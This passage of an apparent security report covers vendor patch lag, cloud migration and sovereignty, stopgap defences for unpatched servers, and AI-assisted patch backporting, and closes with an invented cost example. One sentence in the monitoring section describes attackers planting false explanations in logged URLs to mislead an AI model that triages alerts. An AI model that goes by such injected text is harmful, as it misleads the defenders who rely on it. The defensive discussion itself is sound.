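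Vendors can also raise the price after a customer has moved. Cawley (2026), in *The next chapter is shaped by what education leaders are asking for*, reports that Microsoft is ending free mailboxes for schools, colleges and universities, which now face large bills to keep their students' mail. Schools also made up half of the PaperCut victims, so the organisations that gain most from having someone else patch their servers may be among those least able to afford a price rise.

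Leaving a managed service can be difficult. Atlassian's Data Center customers can query their database directly, but its cloud customers have to use export files, programming interfaces or Atlassian's own reporting tools. A company that has spent years building automated steps around one product would also have to rebuild them elsewhere, which may be harder than moving the data. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027, but companies would still have to do this rebuilding because products work differently.

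### Sovereignty and disconnected sites

Some organisations worry less about price than about which governments can access their data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers may have to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, such as in a European data centre. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French data to US authorities without French consent.

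Several public bodies have chosen to run more of their own software to reduce their dependence on vendors. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, for example, moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft Exchange to open-source programs in 2025. It now depends less on Microsoft, but somebody still has to patch the new mail servers promptly.

Sites with no outside connection, such as some military networks and industrial plants, cannot use a managed service. Other customers are allowed to use only approved services. Atlassian plans to have versions for more sensitive US government work "ready to be submitted" for approval before Data Center ends, and it has promised to support the affected agencies until the government approves those versions. Without such a promise, a vendor's deadline could leave an agency with software that no longer gets fixes and no replacement it can legally use.

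### The danger during migration

Atlassian estimates that migration normally takes 12 to 16 months for organisations with more than 1,000 users, or two to six months with its free assistance programme. During that time, the old server often needs as much patching as before, but the people who used to patch it are busy with the move. Managers may also be reluctant to approve downtime or pay for upgrades on a machine they expect to switch off.

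Microsoft stopped supporting Exchange 2016 and 2019 in October 2025, before all its customers had moved, and sold a six-month extension to those who needed longer. It later added a second extension, which SC Media's *Microsoft ends extended security updates for Exchange 2016 and 2019* (2026) reported would be the last. The final update, on 13 October 2026, fixed six critical flaws.

Carius warns in *Exchange 2016/2019 Support Ende* that attackers will use patch diffing on each Subscription Edition update to find flaws in the old versions, then attack servers that no longer receive fixes. This is likely to work well because the first release of the Subscription Edition was almost identical to Exchange 2019. The patch lag on each new flaw in an old server lasts until the owner retires the server.

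A company that began a 12-month migration on the day of the last update would run its old server for a year without updates. Upgrading to the Subscription Edition first and migrating afterwards would be safer, even though the company would be upgrading a server it will soon retire. Owners who cannot upgrade could at least block incoming internet connections to the old server.

Old servers can also keep running after a migration. Many companies kept one Exchange server after moving their mailboxes because they needed it to manage accounts, and nobody may notice when it falls behind on updates. Atlassian's Data Center servers will still show old records after 2029, so owners have a reason to keep them running. Atlassian strongly advises disconnecting these servers from the internet because they will get no more security fixes.

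### Between self-hosting and a shared service

Several arrangements let the vendor do more of the patching without putting every customer on the same system:

| Arrangement | Who patches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor hosts a separate copy for each customer | Vendor | More copies to update, usually at a higher price |
| Vendor runs the software on the customer's premises | Vendor, remotely | Needs a connection that an attacker could misuse |
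| Vendor runs the application, customer runs the storage | Each patches its own part | The customer's part can still fall behind |
| A local company runs another vendor's software | Local company | Has to wait for the original vendor's fixes |

Atlassian's Isolated Cloud, GitLab Dedicated and Cognition's new hosted edition all give each customer a separate copy of the software (often called single-tenant hosting). An attacker who breaks into one copy does not automatically reach the others. The copies still share the vendor's employees, its update system and often its administrative accounts, so separation would help little against an attacker who compromised one of those. It helps more against a flaw in the application, if the vendor can update all the copies quickly.

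Vendor-run software on the customer's premises suits organisations that must keep data in their own building. Oracle, for example, installs machines in a customer's data centre and can patch the database on them. The customer keeps physical control but has to give Oracle access, and may still insist on approving the maintenance window. If the customer can postpone updates for months, much of the benefit is lost.

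Progress's file-sharing service, ShareFile, lets customers keep files on storage servers they run themselves. In July 2026, Progress suspended access for four days to the software that controls this storage because of a credible outside threat, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Progress Restores ShareFile Storage Access After Exploit Concerns*. The suspension protected even customers who would have missed a warning, but it left no choice to those who would have preferred to accept the risk and keep working.

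Local operators are mainly a response to worries about sovereignty. In France, Orange and Capgemini set up a company called Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud software for public bodies and other sensitive customers. French staff control the service, but they depend on Microsoft for fixes. If Microsoft patches its own cloud before Bleu gets the fix, Bleu's customers will have a patch lag that Microsoft's own customers avoid. Bleu could shorten the lag by installing fixes without review, but its customers pay it partly to check what Microsoft sends.

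## What protects servers that cannot be patched in time?

If an administrator cannot install a fix right away, the best temporary protection is usually to cut off access to the server from the public internet. This often takes only minutes and works even against flaws nobody has identified. Blocking rules, internal barriers and monitoring also help, but some attacks get past each of them, and few people have measured how many.

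Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. A strong grade requires a confirmed security improvement in large-scale use, and a moderate grade requires some measured result on real software. Neither grade can rest on vendor evidence alone. All other defences are graded weak, often because nobody has measured them rather than because they failed. None of the evidence comes from tests against attackers who use AI.

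| Measure | Does it help against zero-days? | What gets through | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the server off the public internet | Yes | Attackers with a stolen login or a foothold inside | Moderate for reducing the attack surface, weak for isolating unpatchable systems |
| Block known attack patterns | Only once somebody has seen the attack | Reworded attacks | Not graded |
| Limit what the server can reach | Yes, by limiting the damage | Theft of whatever is on the server | Moderate for compartments within software, weak for zero trust |
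| Detect and evict intruders | Yes, if they behave unusually | Fast or quiet attacks | Weak for AI-based detection |
| Remove classes of flaw at the source | Yes | Other kinds of flaw | Strong for memory-safe languages |

### Keeping the server off the public internet

An administrator can set the firewall to accept connections only from the company's VPN or a short list of addresses. Attackers elsewhere then cannot send the request that triggers the flaw. CISA has long told federal agencies to disconnect affected systems they cannot fix, and some large websites restricted access during the PHP2Shell emergency.

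Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies of which security measures work. Managing the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach, consistently ranked first, and frequent patching ranked second. Careful organisations tend to do both and take many other precautions, so these rankings may overstate how much each measure helps.

Lbath and colleagues based their moderate grade on a different kind of evidence. Researchers removed 50–85% of an operating system kernel's attack surface by leaving out features that a machine did not need. Anthropic used an AI model to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before logging in through OpenSSH, a remote login program. These results show that there was less code to attack, but not that fewer attacks succeeded. Lbath and colleagues found government advice on isolating systems that cannot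 be patched, but no measured outcomes.

Isolation fails if the attacker has an employee's password or has already infected a laptop on the network. The VPN gateway may also have flaws, and organisations often take weeks to patch them. Some servers, such as public websites and mail servers, can't be isolated at all because they have to accept connections from strangers.

Isolation is also not a good permanent arrangement for software that no longer gets fixes. SC Media reports that Britain's NCSC advises organisations to replace such systems or bring them back into vendor support.

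### Blocking known attack patterns

A web application firewall reads each request before it reaches the server and rejects any that match a rule. If an attack needs a file name longer than 255 characters, for example, a rule can reject any request that contains one. Administrators can add a rule without restarting the server and can remove it quickly if it causes trouble.

Rules work best when the attack contains something that ordinary users never send. GitLab's October flaws were harder to block with rules because the attack was a regular expression, which ordinary users also submit. A rule would have had to distinguish harmful patterns from harmless ones.

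Attackers can also reword a request to get past a firewall rule. In December 2021 they exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component, by sending text that contained the term "jndi". Some early rules blocked requests containing that term, so attackers split it into pieces that the component reassembled. An AI model could make this easier by trying many variants against a copy of the firewall.

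A rule that blocks a specific attack cannot be written until somebody knows what the attack looks like, but it can arrive before the fix, as Microsoft's Exchange mitigation did in May 2026. General rules, such as one that rejects system commands typed into a web form, may stop some attacks that nobody has seen before. There seems to be no good public measurement of how many attacks temporary rules stop in the days after a fix comes out.

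### Limiting what a compromised server can reach

Segmentation divides a network into parts with firewalls between them. A file-sharing server may need to contact only its database and the vendor's update service. If the firewall blocks everything else, an attacker who takes over the server cannot connect from it to the payroll system. Blocking outgoing connections also stops attacks that need the server to download more tools.

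Running the program under an account with few rights limits the damage further. "Zero trust" extends this idea by checking the user and device on every request, including requests from inside the network.

None of this protects what is on the server. An attacker who takes over a GitLab server, for example, can use the keys stored there over connections the firewall has to allow.

The best evidence for compartments comes from Google's Chrome browser, which began running each website in a separate process. Reports of bugs that let one site access another's data fell from nine to two in six months, according to Lbath and colleagues. The numbers are small, and separating websites inside a browser is different from dividing up a company network. Segmentation might be particularly useful against AI agents, since the models that AISI tested on simulated networks often stalled while moving between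 machines. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Detecting and evicting intruders

Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour, such as a web server opening a command line or creating an administrator account at 3 a.m. These signs can be the same whichever flaw the attacker used, so monitoring can catch zero-day attacks. After a break-in is detected, staff have to disconnect the server, rebuild it from a clean copy and replace any passwords and keys the intruder could have read.

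A person may respond to an alert too slowly. AI agents like those in the PaperCut campaign can break in within seconds, and an intruder can copy files before anyone reads the alert. Software can automatically disconnect a server that shows suspicious activity, but a false alarm then causes an outage.

AI can help sort alerts, though results so far are mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor's report that 80% of its AI system's detections were correct over 120 days of real use, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. In another study, AI missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts in one scenario. Attackers can also mislead a model through the logs it reads. If a server records the address of every page requested, an attacker can request an address containing a false explanation of the attack.

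New Zealand's NCSC also recommends checking whether anyone broke in before the patch. This works only if the logs still exist, so it helps to keep a copy on another machine that the intruder cannot reach.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

In older languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for an input, and attackers can use this to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust normally prevent it. Memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, after Google began writing more new code in memory-safe languages. Using these languages is the only defence that Lbath and colleagues give a strong grade.

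Memory-safe languages do little for an administrator with a vulnerable server today, because only the vendor can rewrite the product and rewriting old code takes years. Many enterprise products already use Java or .NET, which are memory-safe, and attackers have repeatedly broken into them through other kinds of flaw. A memory-safe program can still lack a check on whether a user is allowed to delete a file.

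### Where AI can speed up the defenders

An AI agent could find affected servers by searching network scans, purchase records and configuration files. This might have spared the Australian health agency's teams some waiting. Lbath and colleagues found advice on keeping inventories but no measured results.

AI could also run an update on a copy of the server and write tests for the customer's own plug-ins. In one study of automated updates to software components, which did not use AI, projects accepted 65% of the updates, and 3% caused obvious trouble by stopping the software from building. An AI judge checking whether fixes were correct agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of benchmark cases, which is too few to leave the decision to the model.

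There is more evidence on backporting fixes to older versions, which would help customers who cannot upgrade quickly. *Automated Patch Backporting in Linux* (Shariffdeen, Gao et al., 2021) found that Linux users on older versions often waited more than a month for an adapted fix.

Copying a fix from a new version of the software into an older one is not always enough. Suppose the fix cuts an input to 63 characters because the new version has room for 64. If the old version has room for only 32, the same fix leaves the flaw open. In *PortGPT*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that looks up how the code has changed between versions, rewrites the fix, compiles it and uses any error messages to try again.

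| Study | Task | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| *PortGPT*, earlier test sets | Adapt 1,815 existing fixes | 89% |
| *PortGPT*, new test set | Adapt 146 more complex fixes | 62% |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* | Use PortGPT to adapt 96 fixes that need structural changes | 24% |
| 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) | Write new fixes for six complex flaws, 6,080 attempts | 26% |
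| Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail* | Write new fixes for 64 Java flaws, 319 attempts | 25% |

PortGPT also attempted 18 Linux fixes that had failed to transfer to an older version. It adapted nine, and the Linux maintainers accepted them all. Of the other nine, seven needed large structural changes. The last two applied unchanged but caused new faults, and checking only that a patch applies would have missed them.

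Each attempt took about three minutes and cost $0.19 on average. Li and colleagues advise users to treat the results as suggestions and review them by hand, which is likely to cost far more than the AI. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Replacing it with GPT-5 raised successes on the 146 complex fixes only from 91 to 92.

Yang and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded on 85% of fixes that needed no changes, so results depend heavily on how much the two versions differ. They mostly judged success by comparing the code with the developers' fix. In 45 cases they also tested the patched software against an attack and ran its normal tests, and 80% passed.

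Writing a fix from scratch is harder. 1Password, the password manager company, tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six flaws that each required changes in several places to fix. Of the patches the models wrote, 26% worked cleanly, 20% closed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input, and 54% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models received correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong.

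More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. In one case, the models often blocked certain characters from reaching a dangerous function, when they should have replaced the function with a safer one. An attacker who found another way to write the input might still get past the patch, as they might get past a firewall rule.

Careful checking may matter more than the choice of model. 1Password counted nearly every attempt and acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models' performance. By contrast, OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for selected partners, tests its fixes before passing them on. Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53% of these fixes were later withdrawn, but the figure comes from OpenAI, and a subtly faulty fix might never be withdrawn.

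Most customers should install the vendor's fix if there is one, and with closed software they have little choice. AI-written fixes are more useful to vendors, to Linux distributors and to organisations that maintain their own programs.

An AI model could also draft a temporary blocking rule within minutes, using the same published fix that attackers study. Nobody seems to have published error rates for such rules. CyberScoop reports that in tests by the security company Veracode, 44% of AI-written code samples contained a common type of vulnerability. Those tests covered ordinary programming, but they give administrators a good reason to test an AI-written rule against a working exploit and a day of normal traffic before relying on it.

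### A fix on Wednesday, a maintenance window on Saturday

Suppose an engineering firm runs a file-sharing server that its staff and clients use over the internet. The vendor released a fix for a critical flaw at 9:00 on Wednesday. It is now noon, and the next maintenance window is at noon on Saturday. If an attacker started work when the fix was released and takes 12 hours to build an exploit, as the fastest of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks did, the exploit will be ready at 21:00, 63 hours before the window.

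The costs and probabilities in this example are invented. If nothing is done, the server has a 10% chance of a break-in before Saturday, and a break-in would cost $500,000. Cutting off clients costs $3,000 a day, and switching off the whole server costs $10,000. Requiring the VPN or updating at 20:00 tonight would each remove 90% of the risk. The blocking rule stops half of all attacks.

An emergency update costs $2,000 in overtime and downtime. It also has a 3% chance of failing, which would cost $20,000 on a working day, so the risk of failure adds $600 on average.

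| Option | Chance of break-in | Cost of disruption | Average loss from break-ins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for Saturday | 10% | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Switch the server off until Saturday | 0% | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Add a blocking rule and wait | 5% | $500 | $25,000 | $25,500 |
| Require the VPN until Saturday | 1% | $9,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Update at 20:00 tonight | 1% | $2,600 | $5,000 | $7,600 |
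| Require the VPN now and update at 20:00 | 0.1% | $3,600 | $500 | $4,100 |

The cheapest option needs an emergency maintenance window, and the administrator can use the table to make a good case for one. If managers refuse, the firm should require the VPN until Saturday. The blocking rule is cheaper than the VPN only if losing client access costs more than about $6,800 a day. If the rule stops fewer than about 41% of attacks, even switching the server off is cheaper than using the rule.

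For most flaws, though, the firm can wait. Updating tonight is cheaper than waiting only if the chance of a break-in before Saturday is above about 0.6%. Attackers exploit roughly 2% of published flaws, and about a quarter of those attacks begin within three days. An ordinary flaw therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being exploited anywhere by Saturday, and the chance for any one server is lower. Emergency updates make sense for flaws that strangers can exploit over the internet without logging in, especially in popular products.

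This could change if AI led attackers to exploit 10% of flaws. The chance of an attack somewhere by Saturday would rise to 2.5%. An emergency update would then be worthwhile even for an ordinary flaw if attackers reached about a quarter of the vulnerable servers.

Segmentation and monitoring would reduce the cost of a break-in, but the firm would struggle to set them up properly by Saturday. If it already had them and they cut that cost to $100,000, waiting would cost $10,000 on average, the same as requiring the VPN until Saturday. Requiring the VPN now and updating tonight would still be cheaper, at $3,700.

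On Wednesday afternoon the firm would therefore restrict access to the VPN, copy the logs to another machine and test the update on a copy of the server. At 20:00 it would make a backup, install the update and check that the flaw was closed. It would also search the logs for attacks that predated the fix, in case the flaw had been a zero-day. If it found signs of a break-in, it would have to rebuild the server and replace its keys before letting clients back in.
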